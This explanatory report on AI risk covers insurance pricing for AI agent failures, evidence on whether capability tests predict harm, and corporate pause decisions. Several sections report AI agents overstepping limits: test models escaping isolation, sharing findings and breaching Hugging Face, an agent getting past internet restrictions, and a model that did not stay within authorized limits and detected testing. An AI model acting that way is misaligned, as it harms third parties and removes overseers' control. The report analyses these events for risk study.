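If the customers' losses were independent, the average loss per customer would vary less and less from year to year as the insurer grew. With a shared shock, the standard deviation of that average never falls below a certain level. If q is the chance of the shock, this minimum is:

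√(q × (1 − q)) × (average loss with the shock − average loss without it)

In the example it is about $9,850, nearly five times the expected loss.

Shared shocks also make the insurer's records less informative than their size suggests. Ten years of data on 10,000 companies provide 100,000 yearly observations but cover only ten chances for a faulty update. There is a 90% probability that none occurred, and the insurer would then estimate the expected loss at $1,000, about half the true figure.

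Some customers can avoid part of the damage because AI companies offer several models that fail in different ways, and many firms that build on these models keep a backup from another supplier. To account for this, an insurer would need to know which suppliers each customer uses, but Trout and colleagues say nobody tracks this systematically.

### Which AI risks are insurable?

In 1982 the insurance theorist Berliner proposed eight criteria for deciding whether a risk is insurable. Leung and colleagues condense them into six and apply them to AI. The table compares their assessments of hallucination, where a model states something false as if it were true, and of the failure of a model that many companies use.

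| Test | Hallucination | Failure of a shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Losses happen by chance | Pass | Pass |
| Insurers can estimate probability and severity | Pass | Partly |
| One customer's loss is independent of another's | Pass | Fail |
| The largest possible loss is limited | Pass | Fail |
| Customers can afford a premium that covers the risk | Pass | Fail |
| Customers don't cause the loss on purpose or take less care once insured | Pass | Pass |

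All customers can claim at once, so the largest possible loss grows with the number of customers. An insurer that held enough money to cover that loss would have to charge more than customers would be willing to pay.

The perfect score for hallucination seems generous. Insurers will quote a price for covering it, but none has published its losses, so outsiders can't tell whether the prices are right. Hallucinations also aren't always independent. A false answer caused by one company's badly organized files is unlikely to affect others, but an update that makes a popular model invent more facts would affect many companies at once.

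If criminals use the model to exploit software flaws, the losses would also be far from independent, since thousands of hospitals may run the same vulnerable program. A victim doesn't choose to be attacked, so its loss can still count as accidental. But Trout and colleagues expect insurers will always struggle to price criminal misuse of AI, partly because insurance can encourage crime. For example, a gang can demand a higher ransom from a victim whose insurer will pay.

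### Substitutes for missing records

One way to fill the gaps is to use the costs of similar losses that didn't involve AI. A company faces much the same lawsuit whether its chatbot or its employee copies a protected text. Xu and colleagues collected 31 public events with known costs, including an $812 award over Air Canada's chatbot, a $460 million loss from a faulty trading program at Knight Capital in 2012, and about $300 million in damage to the shipping company Maersk from the NotPetya malware in 2017. The largest loss was $2.3 billion, from the 2024 attack on the US payments company Change Healthcare.

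These figures indicate how large a loss can be, but not how often an AI agent will cause one. They are also of different kinds, since the Change Healthcare amount is a company projection and others are court settlements. An attack by a capable model could cause a larger loss than any listed here, for example if it used several unknown flaws at once.

Another option is to pool private records. In the United States, malpractice insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists created the Closed Claims Project in response to rising premiums in the 1970s. The project studies confidential claims to find out what went wrong. It turned its findings into safety recommendations, and insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for those who adopted them. The share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% in the 1970s to 32% by the 1990s, and deaths under anesthesia fell from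 one in 10,000 patients to one in 100,000.

Trout and colleagues report that many experts consider the project a major cause of this improvement, but it is hard to say how much it contributed because drugs and equipment also improved. The claims alone couldn't have shown that anesthesia was ten times safer, because the share of claims involving death can fall when fewer patients die or when more patients sue over minor injuries. Researchers also needed to know how many operations took place.

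AI companies could pool near misses as well as losses, as pilots do through a confidential reporting system run by NASA. Suppose agents try to delete a live database 200 times in every million tasks, and tests show that the safeguard against this fails once in 1,000 attempts. An analyst can then calculate an expected rate of one deletion in five million tasks before any deletion happens. The estimate would be too low if the safeguard failed more often in the situations where agents try hardest.

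Developers have little reason to share near misses that could embarrass them, so Trout and colleagues think some reporting will have to be mandatory. They also cite evidence that insurers have at times helped customers hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits.

Catastrophe models start from causes instead of past losses. For hurricanes, modelers simulate thousands of storms, place each one over a map of insured buildings, and use wind speed and building type to estimate the damage. This produces a curve that shows, for instance, the loss an insurer should expect to exceed once in 100 or 250 years. Like disaster research, the method combines hazard, exposure and vulnerability.

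Cyber insurers have modeled failures of large cloud computing companies for years, and a similar model could cover an AI supplier. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers and 40% of them rely on one supplier, which stops working for three days. Half of those 4,000 customers can switch to a backup. The other 2,000 lose $50,000 a day each:

2,000 × 3 × $50,000 = $300 million

If only a quarter could switch, the loss would be $450 million. An insurer can check this part of the model, for example by asking customers to practice switching. Estimating how often a supplier will fail for three days is much harder, and modelers would mostly have to ask experts, as in the second view. An insurer can therefore learn from a catastrophe model how much money it might need and still not know how likely it is to need that money.

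### How underwriters propose to price AI agents

Trout and colleagues want insurers to use test results until they have enough claims data. Evaluators would measure how often an agent fails under realistic conditions, and red teams, testers who try to make it fail, would find out how bad a failure could be. The insurer would multiply the probability of failure by its severity and the amount of use. It would then adjust the result for the agent's design, the customer's industry and the risk of many claims at once, and add a profit margin.

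For example, suppose an agent gives an unjustified refund in two of every 10,000 test conversations, and the average refund is $300. A company with a million conversations a year can expect 200 of these mistakes, costing $60,000. To keep 10% of the premium as profit, the insurer would divide this by 0.9 and charge about $66,700, before any adjustments. Tests have the advantage of measuring the current version of the agent, but this price is right only if real customers behave like the ones in the test. The formula is a sketch, and its designers don't report using it to predict actual claims.

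Xu and colleagues argue that an insurer should price each task, because an action that is harmless in a test environment can be disastrous in a bank. Their method scores every action in the agent's log, mainly by how hard it would be to undo, then combines the scores with the value of what the agent could damage.

In one of their examples, an agent repairs some code and then updates a company's live database without a trial run. Its six opening actions only read files and add no risk. The database update accounts for most of the danger, and the method puts the chance of failure at 22.1%. With an assumed loss of $29,200, the expected loss is $6,453. The premium also includes 30% of the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, a 5% markup on the expected loss and a $50 fee:

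1.05 × $6,453 + 0.3 × $18,327 + $50 ≈ $12,324

The team used no insurers' claims for these figures and took the scale of losses from the 31 public events. To check that its categories covered the main kinds of loss, it compared them with 10,037 incidents in a public cyber database, and all but one fitted at least one category. Expert reviewers then accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, but they fully endorsed the reasoning behind the loss in only 53.7% of cases and partly endorsed it in the rest.

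In a market simulated by Xu and colleagues, setting prices by task reduced the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569, but the "true" losses came from the simulation they designed. They say that the expert review supports their categories but doesn't confirm the dollar amounts. They present their results as evidence about which pricing policies work better, and don't claim to know how often agents will cause claims or what final price an insurer should charge. They also exclude general-purpose agents, whose tasks vary too much to build up comparable records.

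In their simulation, premiums with the 30% allowance for the worst cases covered claims and administration in only 23.8% of trials. Raising the allowance to 100% increased this to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought insurance. Even with better information about each agent, insurers still needed to hold a lot of money for rare, large losses.

### Will insurers supply the data or withdraw?

Trout and colleagues think that companies could buy several billion dollars of cover for ordinary losses from AI agents by 2030, provided that insurers share data and agree on standards. Insurers in new markets usually guard their data for a competitive advantage, but AI data go out of date so quickly that there is less to gain from keeping them secret. A record of how often a chatbot invents facts is also less sensitive than a record of how hackers got into a network.

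The history of cyber insurance is a reason to doubt that loss data for AI systems can be built. Major insurers set up a partnership to share cyber data only in 2021, decades after the first policies, and estimates suggest that insurance covers between 1% and 10% of cyber losses across the economy. Trout and colleagues present the delay in sharing data as a mistake that AI insurers can avoid. However, the competition that kept cyber data private also exists in AI insurance, and they expect AI insurers to keep their data private by default.

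Some insurers are already withdrawing cover for AI. In January 2026, new standard wording took effect that lets US insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies, and the insurer W. R. Berkley has filed a much broader exclusion. Leung and colleagues compared 26 insurance products and exclusions with 55 AI threats. Of the cases that the public material addressed, 52.7% were described as covered, 19.7% were excluded and 27.5% were unclear. These figures come largely from marketing, so the share of claims that insurers would pay may be lower.

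The pessimists' case is strongest for catastrophes. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon argues that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company but can't easily price an AI supplier's mistake that harms many customers at once. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers rushed to exclude terrorism from their policies. This grounded airlines and halted construction projects until the US government stepped in. A first AI catastrophe might similarly give insurers the data they lacked but also drive them out of the market.

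In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) doubts that insurance for AI catastrophes will develop without government action. A company can't lose more than it owns, so it has little reason to insure against damage far greater than that. Trout suggests requiring the main AI developers to buy catastrophe cover from a single specialized insurer, ideally one they own jointly. Critics of using insurers to make industries safer argue that insurers often underprice risks to win customers. A single insurer would have no competitors to undercut, but developers who owned it might still prefer low premiums to accurate ones.

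The two sides are closer than they first appear. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer almost no cover for catastrophes above $50 billion, and want governments to take on most of that risk. The pessimists can accept that insurers will learn a lot about small losses, such as mistaken refunds and deleted files. They still disagree with Trout and colleagues about whether records of small losses can help predict very large ones.

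Whether data on small AI losses can help predict large ones depends on whether both have the same causes. An agent that deletes a small firm's database could do the same to a bank, so a severity curve based on small deletions may help estimate the losses from large ones. But a million refund claims would not help an insurer estimate the chance that someone uses a model to make a biological weapon, which is among the risks that most worry governments.

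### What evidence would settle the question

For ordinary losses, a few years of claims could be enough. An insurer could use test results and customers' expected usage to predict its claims, publish the prediction, and compare it with the actual claims. If it predicted 100 independent claims, a result between about 80 and 120 would be consistent with the method, while 300 would mean the tests were missing something. The insurer would have to record the model version and usage for every customer, including those who made no claim. Leung and colleagues recommend collecting claims data through regulators, which would get around insurers' reluctance to publish.

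The same records would show whether the severity curve can be trusted. If the largest claims have the same causes as the small ones, insurers will have better grounds for extending the curve. If each large claim involves something new, insurers will have to rely on catastrophe models.

Leung and colleagues also make predictions that could be proved wrong within one to two years. They expect more products that explicitly cover AI, more AI exclusions in older policies, and fewer policies that leave AI coverage unclear. Early losses that caused the specialist insurers to cut back would count against this prediction. They also expect insurers to limit or exclude claims caused by the failure of a shared model. If a major supplier's failure caused losses for many customers but the insurance market changed little, they would conclude that shared failures are less of a problem than they thought.

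Researchers cannot feasibly wait long enough to measure the rate of catastrophes. They can only test the steps of a catastrophe model separately, such as how quickly hospitals install an urgent patch or how many companies can actually switch to another supplier within a day. These tests can show that a model needs correcting, but a model that passes them still depends on someone's estimate of how often the first step occurs.

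## Does measured capability predict harm?

A capability measured by a test leads to harm only if three conditions are met. The model must also have that capability outside the test. Someone must then try to misuse it, or the model must act without permission. The attempt must also get past the target's defenses. Even an accurate score can predict harm poorly if any of these conditions is more or less likely to be met than expected.

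In the worked example for the second view, a model that exploits 40 of the 50 test flaws raises expected harm from $40 million to $540 million a year. With the same test score, expected harm would be $270 million if the experts had underestimated companies' defenses and only half as many attacks succeeded. The model would add $230 million of that, still above the regulator's limit of $200 million. If criminals also made half as many attempts as the experts predicted, the model would add only $95 million and need no safeguards.

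### What safety benchmarks count

Many AI benchmarks test how safely a model behaves, for example whether it refuses harmful requests. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 166, or 79%, use a pass-or-fail rate as their main or only measure. With such a measure, an insult and a set of weapon instructions can each count as one failure.

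Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those include a justification for the levels, such as earlier research or industry standards. The other 22 rely on the designers' own judgment or a language model's labels, or come with no explanation. An analyst placing a model on an impact matrix could therefore take a reasoned severity level from only one benchmark in 15.

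A failure rate isn't the likelihood of harm either, because people don't send requests in the same proportions as a benchmark does. Yu and colleagues suggest a correction:

frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, and estimate how common each kind of request is from a collection of real conversations. The frequencies they report for the last two categories don't follow from their formula, so the table gives recalculated values for all four.

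| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Requests answered, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,010 |

The model would answer about six times as many sexual requests as violent ones, although violence looks like the biggest problem from the refusal rates alone. These counts still leave out severity, and the 11 answers about self-harm might do more damage than all the others. The counts also describe ordinary users, so a few criminals could cause most of the harm while barely affecting these shares.

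Another limitation is that 170 of the benchmarks test only for dangers their designers already knew about, using triggers chosen in advance, while just two test for unforeseen dangers.

### Novices in a laboratory

By early 2025, models were doing very well on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post for METR (2026) by one of the people who then ran a trial of whether such models help beginners in a real laboratory.

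*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model the main laboratory steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Most of the researchers work at Active Site, a research organization, and the Frontier Model Forum helped fund the study.

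The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use it with the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers also turned off the models' software that normally blocks dangerous requests. Participants received safety training and a four-hour introduction to AI models, but nobody taught them the laboratory work. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

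| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The main result was that four people completed the three core tasks with AI and five did without it. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have done better.

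The AI group did better at growing cells. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the AI group's favor about 6% of the time for all participants and 2.5% of the time for regular attenders. This is some evidence that AI helped, but the researchers compared the groups on several tasks, which makes one favorable result less surprising. People in the AI group also got further before they gave up or ran out of time. A larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

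After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimate that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval is 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could reduce the chance of success by about a quarter or more than double it. If nothing else in a risk model changed, expected harm would change by the same factor as the chance of success.

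The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is therefore weak evidence against a moderate benefit from AI and somewhat better evidence against a very large one.

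The trial also doesn't measure the most a model could help a determined attacker. Participants could study only during sessions, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to a model. An attacker might practice longer and use the models better. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and its materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and didn't ask anyone to join the tasks into one continuous project. It is hard to tell whether these differences make the trial understate or overstate the risk. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate.

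### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

The trial's implications for newer models depend on why the older ones helped so little. A model that gives more accurate written advice could help novices a lot if they failed because the advice was wrong, but it may not help much if they failed because they lacked manual skill.

Some evidence suggests that a lack of manual skill mattered. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells. But a later study of the participants' notebooks and AI conversations suggests that bad advice mattered too.

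Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) worked with researchers from RAND and the biosecurity organization SecureBio on *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, which examines a task where participants had to choose pieces of DNA from a supplied set and join them. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right pieces but only 12 completed the task, so it looked as if nearly four-fifths of them had failed at the lab work.

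The notebooks showed that many of these people had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. In their final attempt, only 29 people used both the right pieces and a workable method. Since 12 of them succeeded, the success rate for the manual part may have been as high as 41%, rather than 21%.

If a better model had given correct advice to all 60 people who requested materials, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task, roughly twice as many as did. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work.

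Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly worded questions better. This is a good reason to expect more uplift from newer models, but the evidence only covers the models' advice, which people still have to carry out. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, so the estimate of 1.4 is a baseline from mid-2025, and the current figure could be considerably higher.

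### A simulated company network

For cyberattacks, evaluators can test more of the chain without human participants, since a model can carry out an attack itself. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network that an attacker can take over completely in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model was the first to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder reports that a newer version completed all 32 in six of ten attempts.

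Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. The result also depends on the budget, because the model was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens. An attacker with a larger budget might get more out of it. The first version failed a second simulation, of an industrial site, but the newer version soon completed it, so the failure was not proof that the model lacked the ability.

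These are reasons to think the test understates what the model can do. But the simulated network is easier to attack than many real ones. It has no staff looking for intruders and no defensive software, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI also gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. AISI concludes that the model can take over small, poorly defended networks once it is inside, but AISI can't say whether the model could defeat good defenses.

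Even modest defenses could make a large difference over 32 steps. Suppose defenders have an independent 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each step. The chance that the attacker gets through every step unnoticed is:

0.95³² ≈ 19%

A model that succeeds 30% of the time without defenders would then succeed about 6% of the time, or about 22% if the defenders' chance were 1% per step. A model that learned to work quietly would do better, but the simulation gives it no reason to be quiet.

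A 6% success rate can still lead to a lot of harm. An attacker who targeted 100 such networks would expect to take over about six. The total damage depends on how many networks attackers can reach and how often they try, which a simulation of one network does not measure.

### How many people would try?

The number of attempts is the link with the least evidence. In both the laboratory trial and the network simulation, the researchers assigned the task, so the results can't show how many criminals would try the same thing. Public incident databases rarely help, because victims seldom know which model an attacker used.

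In the laboratory trial, people with AI were more likely to start each task. Beginners often got stuck before doing any practical work, for example because they couldn't work out which materials they needed, and the models helped some of them past this point. If the same is true of people who want to cause harm, AI could increase the number of serious attempts even if it doesn't increase the share that succeed.

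In the risk formula, a 50% rise in the number of attempts adds as much expected harm as a 50% rise in the success rate. But the trial's participants had already agreed to take part and were paid by the hour, so it can't measure how many people AI would persuade to make an attempt.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI models caused harm that no person had intended. OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

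OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that most of the activity came from a research model the company had never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers, played a smaller part. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI has said that Astra was not involved. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that another model from Astra's family gained unauthorized access to OpenAI's own systems in a separate test.

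OpenAI had rated Sol as High for cyber capability, one level below Critical. In tests on two web browsers, Sol had found flaws and built parts of an attack, but had not produced a complete attack without help. OpenAI's first statement on the incident described the research model as "even more capable" than Sol, but its August summary doesn't give that model a capability level.

The breach exposes a weakness in testing models one at a time. Agents that were supposed to work separately found ways to communicate and share their discoveries, which OpenAI says gave them abilities well beyond those of a single agent. When it introduced Sol, OpenAI had warned that benchmark thresholds can't capture every way of using a model or combining it with other tools. The breach doesn't prove that OpenAI rated Sol wrongly, because Sol was not the main cause.

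An evaluator who looked only at the models' scores would have counted the tasks that contributed most to the incident as failures. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before July. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident, and the agents' persistence on them led to the breach.

Containment and safeguards seem to have mattered at least as much as capability. To find out what the models could do, OpenAI had run them without many of the protections in customers' versions. It later repeated the test with the software and standing instructions it uses for ChatGPT, and found that these could make a model with the same underlying ability more than 100 times less likely to break into the surrounding systems.

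OpenAI also believes that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the company improved the monitoring using what it learned from the incident. OpenAI had some warning at the time, too. In late May, one of its teams saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission, but the staff who dealt with a related problem in early July didn't know how serious this was.

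The known damage was limited. The agents obtained some private data and passwords, and OpenAI says its own customers lost nothing. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, then disclosed it on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's security system raised an alert. A company with weaker defenses might have suffered much more from the same models.

### How each view reads the evidence

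Supporters of fixed capability thresholds have to explain why models that outscored virologists on written tests barely helped novices in the trial. A threshold based on those tests would have required safeguards in 2025 against a danger the trial could not detect. Supporters can answer that safeguards take months to build and that newer models have already stopped making some of the mistakes that held novices back. If so, the threshold would have served its purpose by giving developers about a year to prepare.

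The Hugging Face incident is harder for them to explain. They can say that OpenAI measured Sol's capability correctly but failed to apply its protections during internal tests. A framework could fix this by covering internal use as strictly as release. But the company would also need to test what many copies of a model can do together, since a threshold set for one agent may be too high for a thousand working together.

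The trial lets people who estimate risk replace a guess with a measurement, though an imprecise one. It also gives them a reason to distrust experts. Specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. In the trial, 6.6% completed them without AI, which is compatible with the forecast given the small numbers, but the 5.2% who completed them with AI were too few to fit it. According to METR, several people lowered their estimates of the risk afterwards. A developer who had relied on the forecasts would have overestimated the success rate of novices using those models about fivefold. Supporters of the second view have the most to gain from more trials, because their risk models depend on expert estimates of this kind.

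The Hugging Face incident fits the third view best, because the danger from the same models changed with their surroundings. A warning level based on expected impact could have risen when OpenAI removed the usual protections. But it might have stayed low, because an assessor would have concluded that a model on isolated machines could reach almost nothing. In Mehta's formula for effective compute at risk, for example, such a model has very little reach. To avoid this mistake, an assessor has to estimate how likely the isolation is to fail and what the model could reach if it did.

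On this evidence, capability tests can help people decide which dangers to investigate, but grading those dangers by impact also requires separate estimates of attempts, defenses and losses.

### What data would settle the question?

The most useful evidence would come from repeating the laboratory trial with each generation of models. The post for METR recommends a new trial about every six months, alongside the benchmarks that companies can run before each release. The first trial cost $1.9 million, within the range for creating a leading biology benchmark. However, it took four people more than a year. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model is relatively easy.

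Researchers could give different groups of novices models with different benchmark scores. If the novices' success rose with the scores over several model generations, developers would have good reason to use those scores as thresholds. If it didn't, the benchmarks would be measuring something that novices don't need or can't use.

If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, researchers need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. About 80 in each group, roughly the size of the first trial, would give the same chance of detecting a rise of 15 percentage points. Repeating that trial at the same size would therefore probably miss a doubling.

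It may also become harder to find people willing to work without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in METR's trials with software developers. More and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to give up AI, so the trial probably lost many of the people whom AI helps most. The researchers think this makes their estimate of the benefit too low. Laboratory novices may be less attached to AI than programmers are, but they too may come to expect it.

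One solution is to compare two models with each other rather than with no AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants spent eight hours making a program for training AI run faster. People who used the newer model, Claude Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The result is preliminary and comes from a single task in AI research, where a computer can do nearly all the work. The same design in a biology laboratory would show whether a new model helps novices more than the last one did, but not how much either helps compared with no AI.

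Trials with novices also leave out some of the most dangerous cases, such as a team of experts trying to design a new weapon. Researchers would struggle to recruit enough experts and to define success at something nobody has done before. They would also need strict oversight, because a successful participant might produce something dangerous.

AISI plans to add defenses to its cyberattack simulations, including monitoring and staff who respond during an attack. If it added them one at a time, it could measure how much each reduces a model's success rate. Developers could supply some of the missing data on attempts by publishing how many accounts they close for trying to attack real systems, and which models those accounts used. These figures would leave out criminals who run their own copies of a model, but a sharp rise in closed accounts after the release of a more capable model would be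 evidence that capability affects how often people attempt attacks as well as how often they succeed.

If a trial shows that a model on a company's own servers gives novices too much help, the company can still tighten its safeguards. If the company plans to publish a model's weights, it has to decide before release, based largely on test scores.

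## Should a threshold bind, and who acts on it?

When a test shows that a model has crossed a threshold, somebody still has to stop the training or hold back the release. If the threshold is binding, the developer must pause or add safeguards, whatever it thinks at the time. Otherwise, crossing the threshold only starts a discussion, and the developer then decides case by case.

### Rules and judgement

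The main reason for a binding rule is that people make excuses under pressure. Suppose a company has promised to withhold any model that can exploit 40 of 50 test flaws, and its new model exploits 41. Staff might say that two of the flaws were too easy or that the testers gave the model unusually good tools. They could be right, but nobody would have checked so carefully if the model had scored 39.

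Competition adds to the pressure. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, a podcast transcript, points out that a company that holds back loses customers, investors and researchers to rivals every week. Even if all the companies agree that a slowdown would make AI safer, none wants to go first.

One argument for judgement is that early thresholds are often wrong. A threshold based on virology tests would probably have been too strict for the models in the laboratory trial, while OpenAI had rated one of the models that broke into Hugging Face below Critical. A company bound by a bad rule must either follow it or break it and make its other rules less credible.

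The other argument is that a developer who stops alone may only fall behind its rivals. The blogger Scott Alexander supports a worldwide pause but opposes urging companies to stop regardless of what their rivals do. He thinks a worldwide pause probably won't happen, and that without one, people will depend on having careful companies among the leaders. Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, published in his newsletter, thezvi. He holds that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

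Both arguments for judgement can be answered while keeping the threshold binding. A company can revise a bad threshold on a fixed date, before any model is close to it. A government can apply the same threshold to every company, so that none has to stop alone.

### Pledges that depend on rivals

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's original promise to pause if its safeguards weren't ready in time. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company reasoned that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

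The newsletter Transformer headlined its report on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. Anthropic later pledged to slow down only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that Anthropic will never have to keep this pledge, because at least one rival will always refuse. The February condition has a similar weakness. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since written that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so any company's lead will seldom be large.

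Since 2025, OpenAI's framework has also allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to 80,000 Hours. Under both policies, a company's safeguards could therefore be weakest when competition is most intense.

### Four decisions to hold back

In September 2026 OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the company did this for safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost", but doesn't mention a capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, links the pause to a series of security incidents. In one, an AI agent reached a public chatbot during a training task.

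That incident happened on 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead tied the pause to earlier cases in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. In both accounts, OpenAI paused training because of something its agents had done.

Later that month, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) described a second decision. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it because the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorized to do in internal tests. This decision did rest on a test, but the reports don't mention a preset score that the model had failed to reach.

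On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, or how well its behavior matches human intentions. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

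The table compares these decisions with OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in August.

| Decision in 2026 | Immediate reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI restricts work on Astra | Cyber tests could not rule out Critical capability | Written threshold |
| OpenAI halts training of its most capable models | Agents got around their restrictions | Judgement after incidents |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits | Judgement based on tests |
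| Anthropic delays pretraining | Security and alignment were not yet good enough | Judgement |

Three of the four decisions came from judgement, which supports the view that written thresholds miss important dangers. Anthropic's delay went beyond what its weakened pledge seems to require. But the table includes only cases where a company held back. If a company considered a pause and decided against it, outsiders would probably never know.

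Astra's release shows that a developer can still have a lot of discretion after its model crosses a written threshold. According to 80,000 Hours, the model could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and outside testers told OpenAI they couldn't establish whether it was safe. OpenAI released it anyway. Crossing the threshold required OpenAI to restrict the model, but did not give the testers a veto.

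People can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In November, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company appears to have crossed it already. A binding threshold therefore needs a precise definition and somebody other than the developer to apply it.

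Outsiders can't easily check a voluntary pause either. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and that the company alone decides when its safety work is finished. Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in an October legal filing for investors. The delay is more likely to be real because a false statement in the filing could lead to legal action, but the filing doesn't show how much the delay achieved.

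It is also unclear how much a company loses to competitors by pausing. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. But Anthropic also released new models in November, and its shares rose by about 7% on the morning it announced the delay. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the pause. The full loss may not be clear until the delayed model comes out.

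### OpenAI's proposal: shared limits based on perplexity

In November both companies proposed rules that would apply to their rivals too. OpenAI's proposal came first, on 22 November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests that developers agree on a limit that none of them will cross until they can understand and monitor AI behavior better, then set further limits in the same way. They would define these limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token in a text it hasn't seen.

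Suppose a model has to predict two tokens. It gives the correct first token a probability of 50% and the correct second one 12.5%. The typical probability is the square root of their product:

√(0.5 × 0.125) = 0.25

Perplexity is 1 divided by this number, or 4. The model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A better model might assign the same tokens 80% and 20%, for a typical probability of 40% and a perplexity of 2.5. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

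OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity, measured on its own internal code. The table converts these approximate figures, assuming the usual natural logarithms.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
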